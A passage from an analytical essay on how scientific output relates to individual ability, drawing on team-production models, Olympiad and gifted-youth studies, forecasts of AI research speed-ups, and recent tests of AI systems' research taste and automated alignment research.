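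A team's output may not be just the sum of its members' contributions, however. *Teams* (2021) compares economists' solo work with the papers they wrote in pairs. Joint output was highest when both authors were in the top quarter for solo work, and there were signs that strong partners gain more from each other than weak ones do. The best economists also tended to work together, so a count of their joint successes would not separate an economist's ability from the benefit of strong coauthors.

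### One genius in an ordinary team

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) used data on 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents to find out how individual ratings combine. In their model, each person has a rating *a*, based on citations, and the expected impact of a paper by n people is

$$y = \beta_n \left(\frac{a_1^{\rho} + a_2^{\rho} + \dots + a_n^{\rho}}{n}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\beta_n$ is the general advantage of working in a team of n, and ρ determines whether the stronger or the weaker members matter more. The rest of the formula is a generalised mean, which includes several familiar averages as special cases. For partners rated 100 and 10, it gives:

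| ρ | Type of mean | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | (100 + 10)/2 | 55 |
| Approaching 0 | Geometric | √(100 × 10) | 32 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 2/(1/100 + 1/10) | 18 |

Ahmadpoor and Jones found that the formula that best fit a team's impact was typically close to the harmonic mean of its members' individual ratings. Teams had a substantial advantage over people working alone, but the advantage shrank as the members' ratings grew further apart.

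With a harmonic mean, improving the weaker partner helps far more than improving the stronger one. In a pair rated 10 and 100, raising the 10 to 20 lifts the mean from 18 to 33, while raising the 100 to 200 lifts it only to 19. The mean can't exceed 20 while the weaker partner stays at 10, however good the stronger one is. In a team of five people rated 10, replacing one with someone rated 100 raises the mean from 10 to about 12.

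The rule also favours putting the best people together. Suppose two researchers are rated 100 and two are rated 10. If each strong researcher works with a weak one, each pair has a mean of 18, for a total of 36. If the two strong researchers work together and the two weak ones do the same, the total is 110. Under an arithmetic mean, both arrangements would give 110. In the data, people did tend to work with others of similar rating.

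This pattern makes sense if each member does a different part of the work and one badly done part can spoil the paper. But it could also come from how projects are assigned. A leading scientist may save her best idea for a strong colleague and give a new student a small, safe project. The student's low rating would then indicate that the project was modest, but it wouldn't have caused the modest result.

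A typical value of ρ is also a poor guide to the rare problem that a single insight can solve, where the best member may matter most. And the model covers only the joint paper. A student who learns from a star may do better work for decades, as the German dismissals suggest, so adding a genius to an ordinary team could be worth much more than the improvement in the team's next paper.

### Do collaborators make people productive?

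Frota and colleagues' study of Brazilian research fellows supports the view that productive scientists attract coauthors, rather than that coauthors make them productive. It covers 2.4 million articles listed in the fellows' own online CVs.

The number of coauthors followed a geometric distribution fairly closely among fellows with similar numbers of publications. The standard deviation of such a distribution almost equals its mean, so a group averaging 100 coauthors should have a standard deviation of about 99.5.

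Next they generated artificial data for each direction. The artificial data resembled the real data when publications determined the typical number of coauthors (p = 0.40), but not when the number of coauthors determined publications (p = 0.01). Inequality in publications also rose steadily with years since the doctorate, while inequality in coauthors rose much less regularly. We would expect this if success mainly brings more output, which then attracts collaborators. A productive laboratory head, for example, wins grants and hires students who become her coauthors.

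In separate tests of each field, the reverse direction was rejected only in engineering and in the exact and earth sciences, and biology was borderline. None of these results would be significant after correcting for testing eight fields, but three such results together are unlikely to be due to chance.

A more basic weakness is that the method assumes a geometric distribution in both directions. The low p-value may mean only that publications follow a different distribution among people with the same number of coauthors. Frota and colleagues chose the geometric distribution deliberately, because a more flexible one would have hidden the asymmetry they wanted to measure. Their count also treats a lifelong collaborator and someone who once ran an instrument as equal coauthors.

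Frota and colleagues also cite a study by Ductor that followed economists over time, which can't be done with career totals, and found that coauthorship did raise their productivity. Both effects may be real, and their relative strength may differ between laboratory science and economics.

### The Ortega hypothesis

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1930 that experimental science owed much of its progress to mediocre people, because specialisation lets someone of ordinary talent do useful work in a narrow area. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole named this the Ortega hypothesis in 1972 and argued against it. They examined physicists' citations and found that even minor papers relied disproportionately on work by a small, eminent group. They suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

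Lutz Bornmann and two co-authors ran a much larger test in 2010, using papers published in 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences. They reasoned that if Ortega was right, highly cited papers should draw on moderately cited work as much as other papers do. But in all four areas, highly cited papers were more likely than moderately cited ones to cite other highly cited papers.

But differences between topics could also produce this result. If papers on one topic average 50 citations and papers on another average 5, and authors cite papers on their own topic at random, highly cited papers will mostly cite other highly cited papers. This would happen even if no paper depended on the best earlier work.

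Reference lists also leave out most of the ordinary work behind a discovery. A breakthrough paper may cite a famous synthesis but none of the 50 routine measurements behind that synthesis. Other contributions, such as a purified crystal or a warning that an experiment doesn't work, never appear in a reference list. And since half of the papers from the 2010s have four or more authors, many of the people who wrote the "top" papers may be ordinary scientists.

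Even if the Coles were right about which papers matter, science couldn't safely do without the people who write the others, because nobody knows in advance who will write the important ones. Estimates of Q become reliable enough for decisions about individuals only after 15 to 17 papers. If selection at the start of a career were no better than chance, halving the number of new scientists would halve the number of future stars.

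Ordinary scientists may also be easy to replace one at a time but not all at once. Suppose a researcher is writing a synthesis that relies on measurements from 50 laboratories, each of which took a month to make. Without one of the laboratories, she could make the missing measurement herself and finish about a month later. Without any of them, she would need more than four years to make all 50 measurements.

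## Can the human pattern be extended to minds beyond the best humans?

All the evidence so far comes from people, whose brains are much alike even when their results differ widely. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) reason that if small differences between human minds can produce such large differences in results, a machine somewhat more able than the best human might achieve far more than any human has.

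### The argument from Einstein

The online essay *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* uses Albert Einstein to argue that, around his level, a small improvement in a mind may greatly increase what it can do. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein explained Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid), introduced special relativity and proposed that light comes in separate packets, or quanta. The essay attributes this to his being a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections and at following long arguments without a mistake. His brain had the same basic design as theirs, and he hadn't needed several times as much training.

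The human pattern could extend to minds beyond the best humans because small gains in accuracy can make long arguments much more likely to succeed. Suppose a theory takes 20 steps of reasoning, and one mistake ruins it. A physicist who gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds 12% of the time, while one who gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 82% of the time. Further gains in accuracy add little on this theory, but they make longer ones feasible. With 200 steps, the physicist at 99% succeeds only 13% of the time, while one at 99.9% succeeds 82% of the time.

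A mind beyond the human range might also find it easy to make many discoveries that nobody has been able to make. Humans have had centuries to work through the problems within their reach, and a more able mind would have no competition for the rest.

One reader of the essay objected that Einstein's advantage was creativity rather than intelligence, and another that the easy discoveries of his time are gone. Other physicists were also closer to Einstein's 1905 results than the essay suggests. Marian Smoluchowski published his own theory of Brownian motion in 1906, and Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics of special relativity. Light quanta are a better example of Einstein being ahead of other physicists, since most of them rejected the idea for well over a decade.

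Nobody measured how much better Einstein's mind was, so the claim that it was only "a bit" better is a guess.

### Why output can't stand in for ability

Even when a researcher's lead in output comes from ability rather than luck or resources, it doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. A researcher who produces ten times as much as a colleague may be 10% more able, in a field where small differences in ability have large effects on output, or ten times as able, in a field where output is proportional to ability. Only the first case implies that a slightly more able mind would produce far more.

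To tell these cases apart, we need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on the person's research, preferably one taken before the research began. Test scores are the obvious choice, but the makers of intelligence tests set the scale by rank, adjusting scores to fit a normal distribution. A score of 150 therefore shows how rare a person's performance is, and doesn't mean 50% more ability than a score of 100.

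### Mathematical Olympiad scores

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 1981 and 2000. The IMO is a contest for school students, who solve six problems worth seven points each. The average score was 16 and the standard deviation was 11. The table shows how later achievements changed with 11 more points, calculated from the paper's estimates for a single point.

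| Achievement | All participants | Change with 11 more points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +11 percentage points |
| Speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | +1.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.3 percentage points |
| Mathematics publications | | about +33% |
| Citations to them | | about +60% |

These estimates compare people from the same country and year. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones. The increases in publications and citations are moderate, and are partly due to higher scorers being more likely to become mathematicians at all. The chance of a top honour rose proportionally much more. Among people with doctorates, IMO gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten best mathematics programmes. But 0.2% of 4,710 is only about nine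 people, so this ratio is very uncertain.

A later study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), found a similar pattern using more prizes. It matched Olympiad records with the winners of 126 major science prizes between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 IMO gold medallists had won one of these prizes, compared with roughly one in 150 silver medallists and one in 862 Caltech undergraduates.

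Agarwal and Gaule suggest that talent may matter even more for exceptional research than for routine work. That may be right, but a modest average advantage is enough to produce large ratios among the rarest successes. If two groups' results are normally distributed with the same spread, and one group's average is half a standard deviation higher, its members are about twice as likely to exceed the lower average by one standard deviation and about seven times as likely to exceed it by four.

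Scores may also partly reflect advantages other than talent, by which Agarwal and Gaule mean problem-solving skill in the teenage years, whether it comes from innate ability or practice. A medal could itself help a person's career, so they compared people just above and just below the medal cutoffs. In an early draft, *Talent matters* (2018), they attribute the link between scores and research to underlying talent.

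Circumstances clearly mattered too. At the same score, participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and got 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries (29% and 43% if one converts the logarithms exactly). Each gap is as large as the effect of a difference of about 12 points in score, more than a standard deviation. Some participants from low-income countries may have trained harder for the contest or preferred other careers, but poorer universities and a lack of money probably explain part of the gaps.

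### Children in the top 1%

The other main source is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 people. It chose most of them in the seventh grade, at about 12 or 13, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021). The children took the SAT, an entrance test for American universities, because tests meant for their age would have been too easy to separate the very good from the exceptional.

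Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided participants, all in the top 1%, into quarters by their SAT scores at age 13. *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, a secondary source from RIOT IQ, reports that the top quarter was 3.56 "times more likely" than the bottom quarter to earn a doctorate and 3.01 times more likely to earn a patent. These figures appear to be odds ratios, which exaggerate differences in common outcomes. If 20% of the bottom quarter earned a doctorate, an odds ratio of 3.56 would mean that 47% of the top quarter did, a little over twice as many.

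*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tested in 2008 whether such a gap could be explained by high scorers getting more degrees. It had 1,586 participants, all in the top 1% for mathematics. Among those with the same highest degree, whether a bachelor's, master's or doctorate, people with higher early scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific paper 25 years later.

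These results count against the threshold hypothesis, the idea that beyond a certain level more ability no longer helps. Wai and Brown reviewed the wider research and found little consistent evidence for a threshold. But high scores alone were far from enough. Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) describe a group who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 as children. As adults, 44% had doctorates and 15% held a patent. Wai and Brown cite a correlation of only 0.19 between test scores and creative achievement in science in the general population, though that figure is based mainly on self-reports.

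Schooling is the most obvious confounder. Wai (2010) compared mathematically talented students who had many advanced science and mathematics opportunities before college with those who had fewer. The first group later had more doctorates, publications and patents, even after some adjustment for mathematical ability. Motivation may explain part of the difference, because keen students seek out such opportunities. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) found in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* that interests and lifestyle preferences also mattered.

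The studies of Olympiad contestants and precocious children together make it unlikely that the benefits of ability stop somewhere below the best humans. They are weaker evidence of how large those benefits are, because most of the outcomes they measure are yes-or-no, such as having at least one patent, and don't show how many times as much a more able scientist contributes.

### How forecasters use the human range

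Some forecasters need a number for this anyway, to predict how fast AI research would go if AI systems did it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) gives a central role to research taste, which here also covers choosing experiments and learning from them. The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations higher, a taste of 3.7. So with the same experiments to run, the top researcher makes 3.7 times as much progress. This is close to the factor of 4 that Q gives a physicist at the same distance above the mean.

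The model then assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.55. An AI system gains the same number of standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computing that would produce equally good AI with today's training methods, so it grows with better methods as well as with more chips. Taste also has an upper limit in the model, so its growth eventually falls below the exponential.

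AI Futures Project says some of the model's values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The evidence that taste grows exponentially within the human range is a survey of 12 people. Their answers implied that a standard deviation adds about as much between the 90th percentile and the best researcher as between the median and the best.

Tom Davidson, who built a different model with a colleague, treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. In his illustration, making every researcher one standard deviation better is like tripling their number, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further standard deviation has the same effect, an improvement of nine standard deviations makes progress about 38 times as fast, equivalent to having almost 20,000 times as many researchers. Davidson grants that no number of average people could really replace a genius, and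 he uses the number of people as a unit of measurement. The estimate depends on whether each standard deviation speeds up progress by as large a factor as the last.

His results are sensitive to his assumptions. Under his main settings, ten times as much effective compute makes researchers' progress about 4 times as fast. A cross-check based on a survey of AI researchers gave a factor of about 2.2, and he thought he might have given ability too much weight. Over six tenfold increases in effective compute, a factor of 4 compounds to about 4,100 and a factor of 2.2 to about 110.

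In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how far beyond humans AI might get. He guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability, along with more copies and higher speed. He bases this partly on exams, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. His median guess is six tenfold increases in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. If the AI started slightly below the best humans, it would end up about six standard deviations above them, or 11 above the median of a profession with two million members.

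Greenblatt also considers measuring ability by rank, with each tenfold increase in effective compute improving an AI's rank by a factor of 20. This would make the AI comparable to the best researcher from about ten million Earths. With two million people in the profession on each Earth, that researcher would be only about 7.4 standard deviations above the median. He prefers the standard-deviation scale beyond the human range but thinks rank may work better close to the best humans. He warns that returns to ability might start diminishing sharply just beyond the human range, even if they show no sign of doing so within it.

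### Three curves from the same human data

AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best human is above the median. If the best human is three standard deviations above the median, this AI is nine above it. If research taste keeps growing exponentially beyond the human range, by a factor of 3.7 for every three standard deviations, the AI's taste is about 51 times the median researcher's (3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7) and 14 times the best human's.

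Now suppose that taste is the product of three skills, such as choosing a problem, designing an experiment and interpreting the result, and that each skill has a maximum, as in Zener's model. If the median researcher is at 62% of the maximum in each skill and the best is at 96%, the best is again 3.7 times as good overall ($0.96^3/0.62^3$). But a researcher with perfect skills would be only 4.2 times as good as the median, or 13% better than the best human.

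The maximum could also be much further away. If the best human is at 50% of the maximum in each skill and the median researcher is at 32%, the best is still 3.7 times as good as the median, but perfection is eight times as good as the best. The table compares the three cases, assuming each skill approaches its maximum along an S-shaped (logistic) curve.

| Standard deviations above the median | Exponential | Best human at 50% of each maximum | Best human at 96% of each maximum |
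|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 14 | 9 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 51 | 16 | 4.2 |

Good data on humans could rule out the last column, because its growth already slows noticeably before the best human. The survey of 12 people gives a little evidence against it. In the last column, a standard deviation adds only about 55% as much (on a log scale) between the 90th percentile and the best researcher as it does between the median and the best. The survey's figure was between 95% and 101%, depending on the assumed number of researchers. The middle column gives 94%, which no survey of 12 people could distinguish from 100%.

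A much larger survey wouldn't show which curve is right. The exponential curve and the middle one differ by less than 5% throughout the human range, and luck, schooling and resources affect researchers' results by far more than that. A curve could also follow the exponential up to the best human and then go flat, and no human data would reveal the change. Only about one person in a billion is at least six standard deviations above the average. For nine standard deviations, the figure is about one in nine billion billion, which is far more people than have ever lived.

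Zener's own upper limits on output also varied. With the three factors he used for Los Alamos, the best of a thousand researchers reaches about 83% of the highest possible output, but with the eight he used for Lotka's chemists, the figure is only about 14%.

### A narrow range or a race

Differences between human researchers may understate what is possible because people are so alike. Their brains are similar in size and speed, and nobody can read more than a tiny part of the scientific literature. A machine could differ from the best human in ways that no two humans differ. If variation within this narrow range already makes one researcher several times as productive as another, variation outside it might matter much more.

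Greenblatt thinks the best Go program we could build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, so the best humans were nowhere near the limit of the game. This is good evidence that human ability isn't a natural maximum. But a program could win every game with moves that are each only slightly better than its opponent's, and science doesn't usually reward an idea for being slightly better than a rival's.

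A scientist's success depends partly on rank, which makes differences in ability look larger than they are. Suppose two equally creative scientists work on the same ten problems, and one takes 19 months for each while the other takes 20. The faster one makes all ten discoveries and the other makes none, although without her the world would have waited only one more month for each. Readers then widen the gap by paying more attention to the winner. If much of the heavy tail comes from such races, a mind slightly better than the best human would win nearly all of them but might add little to scientific knowledge.

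Pay can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* estimates that the highest-paid AI researchers may earn over a hundred times as much as an average postdoc, and calls the idea that they are just vastly superior the naive explanation. A company that spends $1 billion on computing could reasonably pay $30 million to someone who makes that computing 3% more effective.

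The argument about races is weaker for problems that no human can solve, because a machine that solves one is more than a month ahead of anyone. The ranking of human scientists gives no evidence of how many such problems there are or how much the answers would be worth.

Experiments on AI systems could replace part of this extrapolation with measurements. Researchers could give systems of different ability the same computing budget, let each choose which experiments to run, and compare how much they learn. If the gains from greater ability did not shrink as the systems passed the best human researchers on the same task, a ceiling just above the human level would be unlikely, at least for that task.

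## What would limit the output of many minds at or above genius level?

Even if ability has no ceiling just above the best humans, research depends on more than ability. A biologist who thinks ten times as fast as her colleagues still has to wait for her cells to grow. Thinking and laboratory work are what economists call complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more useful. A large supply of one may therefore be of little use without the other.

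### What research needs besides intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It consists of millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He compares its possible limits to those of an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes.

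He lists five limits. The first is the speed of the physical world, since experiments on cells and animals take time and often have to be done in sequence. The second is a shortage of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. The third is that some systems are too complex to predict. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring today's conditions a thousand times as accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days. The fourth is the limits people impose through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. (Readers' attention is limited too, as American mathematicians found when Soviet colleagues arrived.) The fifth is physical law.

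Suppose a project takes ten years, with three years of thinking and seven of experiments. If an AI system does all the thinking instantly, the project is only 1.4 times as fast. The project speeds up much more if better thinking also makes some experiments unnecessary.

| Experiments still needed | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 7 years | 1.4 times |
| Half | 3.5 years | 2.9 times |
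| One in seven | 1 year | 10 times |

Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, mainly by running many projects at once. He mentions better choice of experiments only in a footnote. Ten times as many projects would produce ten times as many discoveries, even if each still took seven years. But they would need far more laboratories, and the first results would arrive only in the seventh year. Five discoveries that each depended on the one before would take 35 years. Amodei thinks most important discoveries in biology are independent of each other, but he doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year.

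His case that intelligence would help so much rests on a few discoveries, about one a year, which he thinks account for more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make several of them, which he takes as a sign of skill, though money and reputation can also produce repeated success. He also argues that many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Part of that wait was for experiments, though, since biologists did not show until 2007 that bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses. He notes too that many of these projects were cheap and looked unpromising at first, but we forget the similar projects that failed. These are fair reasons to expect large gains from intelligence,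 but the tenfold figure is a guess, as he says.

It could also be too low. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of the limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Machines of Loving Grace* doubts anyone can be confident that most of the limits are unavoidable.

More minds and better minds may also run into these limits differently. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, add intelligence, I, to a standard formula for a company's output:

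$$Y = A(I) \times F(K, L, I)$$

Y is output, K is capital such as laboratories, and L is human labour. If intelligence is one more input inside F, each additional unit adds less than the last when the other inputs stay fixed. If intelligence is part of A, it multiplies what all the inputs produce together.

Suppose research output is $AK^{2/3}I^{1/3}$, where K is the amount of laboratory capacity, I is the number of equally able minds, and A is how productively they use the laboratories. With the same laboratories, ten times as many minds produce 2.2 times as much, and it takes a thousand times as many to produce ten times as much. But if better minds choose experiments from which they learn twice as much, A doubles, and output doubles with no extra laboratories. The value of a mind above genius level therefore depends heavily on whether it has better judgement or only thinks faster.

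### Genius on demand

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) ask which questions scarce geniuses should work on, and what changes when AI makes genius plentiful. They model questions as points on a line from 0 to 1, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers. People know the answer to only one question, which is in the middle of the line.

A routine worker extrapolates from the known answer, so her guesses get worse with distance until they aren't worth acting on. A genius works out the exact answer from scratch, but the cost of doing so rises with the square of the distance. The inspiration is a story about John von Neumann, who instantly solved a puzzle that most mathematicians solve with a trick, and said he had simply added up the infinite series. At a distance d from the known answer, the two kinds of worker produce these values:

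$$V_R = 1 - \frac{d}{q} \qquad\qquad V_G = 1 - \eta d^2$$

Here q is the distance beyond which a routine worker's guess has zero value, and η is how steeply a genius's costs rise. An AI genius follows the second formula with an η at least as high as a human's. The table uses invented values, with q at 0.25 and η at 2 for humans and 3 for AI.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
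|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Without AI, a manager with few human geniuses should assign them to questions where they add most to what a routine worker would produce. They add nothing at the known answer, 0.38 at a distance of 0.1 from it, 0.88 at 0.25 and 0.50 at 0.5. The manager should therefore start them at the edge of what routine workers can do and leave the most remote questions unanswered. If the geniuses' costs rise very steeply (η above 8 in this example), the best place to start is slightly inside that edge.

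Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses to their model. In the short run, managers leave routine workers where they are. AI takes over the questions near the edge, and human geniuses move to the most remote ones, where their lead over AI is largest (0.25, compared with 0.06 at the edge). In the long run, AI also replaces the routine workers unless its costs rise extremely steeply (η above 16 here).

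The model assigns the most remote questions to human geniuses only because it assumes that AI is no more efficient than they are. If AI's costs rose more slowly with distance than theirs, AI would do better at every distance and human geniuses would have nothing to add. The model therefore applies to AI at genius level but not above it.

The model also omits much of how science works. In it, geniuses find exact answers by thinking, without experiments, and their answers don't become new starting points for anyone else. In real research, answering one remote question can bring many others within reach of routine workers. This is a reason to assign some scarce geniuses to more remote questions than is optimal in the model.

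In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, the economist Luis Garicano (2025) responds to this model by asking what would be scarce once AI was plentiful. Computing power is scarce if there are more valuable problems than AI systems can work on. Good problems are scarce if there is more than enough computing power and AI can work alone. Human time is scarce if every task still needs a person. For example, some AI systems beat radiologists on certain tests by 2017, but hospitals still need a person to take responsibility, and demand for radiologists is at a record high.

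The supply of problems can grow, but someone has to turn each messy need into a clear task and find a way to check the result. Garicano calls the cost of doing this the "packaging cost". Suppose a solved problem is worth 1 and AI solves 80% of the problems it attempts, so a packaged problem is worth 0.8. If packaging costs 0.3, people will keep packaging problems until computing power runs short, but if it costs 0.9, they won't package any, and additional AI systems will sit idle. Garicano is mainly concerned with wages, but the idea applies well to science, because much of what exceptional researchers do is find good questions and ways to test the answers.

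### Can many good researchers replace one exceptional one?

AI companies seem to think that less able researchers can't replace a star, even in larger numbers, since they pay their star researchers more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. Epoch AI attributes part of the gap to what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and a larger number of slightly less able people can't replace her. An improvement to ChatGPT, for example, can reach almost a billion users.

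Another explanation is that AI companies are racing for a prize that may be worth trillions of dollars, so even a slightly better chance of winning is worth a lot to them. Star researchers also know their employers' secrets, including the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and many manage teams.

Epoch AI gives an example in which extra researchers don't make up for the lack of an exceptional one. A company can run ten large experiments at a time. An exceptional researcher gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers barely helps, because they get the same two insights. But if the company had more computing power, a very good researcher could get three insights from 15 experiments, so the exceptional researcher's judgement is worth 50% more computing power.

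The example assumes the very good researchers all think alike. Suppose each of them picks the better of two experiments 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, and a vote of 25 is right 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time, however many take part. Copies of one AI system probably make many of the same mistakes, so a million copies may have only slightly better judgement than one.

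Epoch AI also describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search for ideas as if picking apples from a tree. Each researcher finds a fixed share of the apples still within reach. If that share is half, two researchers find 75% of the reachable apples and ten find 99.9%, so another researcher of the same ability would add almost nothing. A more capable researcher, who could reach higher branches, would still add a great deal.

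It is hard to tell from past progress how much quality matters, because AI companies have hired more researchers and bought more computing power at the same time. A company could find out by randomly assigning different computing budgets to researchers, alone or in teams of different sizes, and comparing what they discover. This would be expensive because some methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the researchers would need to run large ones.

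### Can AI systems recognise good research ideas?

Tests of AI systems are cheaper, and some are designed to measure judgement directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, and the third was in its fellowship programme.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals, all written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and discussed their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt very confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference about 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6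 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, weren't clearly better than chance.

Even the 60% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. If all 19 models had guessed at random, at least one would have had roughly a 40% chance of doing that well. But more reasoning time raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, and raised it by the same amount in the version where it scored proposals one at a time, so its result probably isn't all luck. None of the other four models in this comparison improved in both versions, so more reasoning time doesn't reliably improve judgement.

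Some of the gap between models and people may exist because the models misunderstood the task. Baig and colleagues generated the proposals from questions such as how to anticipate new kinds of attack. Fable 5 was right about 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it did worse than chance on the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

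The human figure also calls for caution, because researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the selection of clear cases. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

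AI systems may be able to learn this kind of judgement. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at rating ideas for management research. Models trained on journals' past decisions did better than both the leading models and human experts. But predicting what journals publish is different from judging what is worth discovering. None of these results yet supports forecasts that AI will have far better research taste than the best human.

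### More attempts or better ideas?

AI systems do much better when a computer can score their ideas. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), also written partly by Anthropic staff, reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small AI models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five copies of Claude worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each copy could train a model for about 30 minutes per attempt, see its score and the other copies' results, and try again.

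For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, and the AI took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the humans.

The humans had only one try, though, and saw no results, while the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts. If all the ideas had come from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per behaviour, would be about one standard deviation above it. The AI could therefore have won without having better ideas on average. Chen and colleagues also say this wasn't a direct comparison.

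They also started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the AI choose its own direction in another 30. The two groups reached similar scores. This suggests that experts' ideas weren't much better starting points than the AI's own. But the AI was free to abandon the experts' ideas, and many rounds of trial and error could have erased any early advantage.

Making many attempts is still valuable, especially when each one is cheap. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while the AI cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training. But the attempts weren't very varied. Almost all (98%) of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach, which built on earlier published work.

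In Chen and colleagues' study, people had already prepared the problem by creating tests for each behaviour, and the same AI model did much worse without such tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. It did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own.

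Opus 4.8 was also no better than chance on *TASTE*. It beat experts' first ideas when it could score every attempt, but did poorly when it had to judge whether an idea was promising. We would expect this pattern if its success came mostly from trying many ideas rather than from better judgement.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics should be one of the best fields for large numbers of AI systems, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five systems on 68 unsolved problems from a collection named after the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the collection, chose the 68 problems from 652 for their interest and difficulty. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can verify proofs. Each had one attempt per problem, with up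 to 72 hours and $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%).

By 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI, which runs the test. That count includes solutions by anyone, so it doesn't show how much was due to better AI, more computing power or human work.

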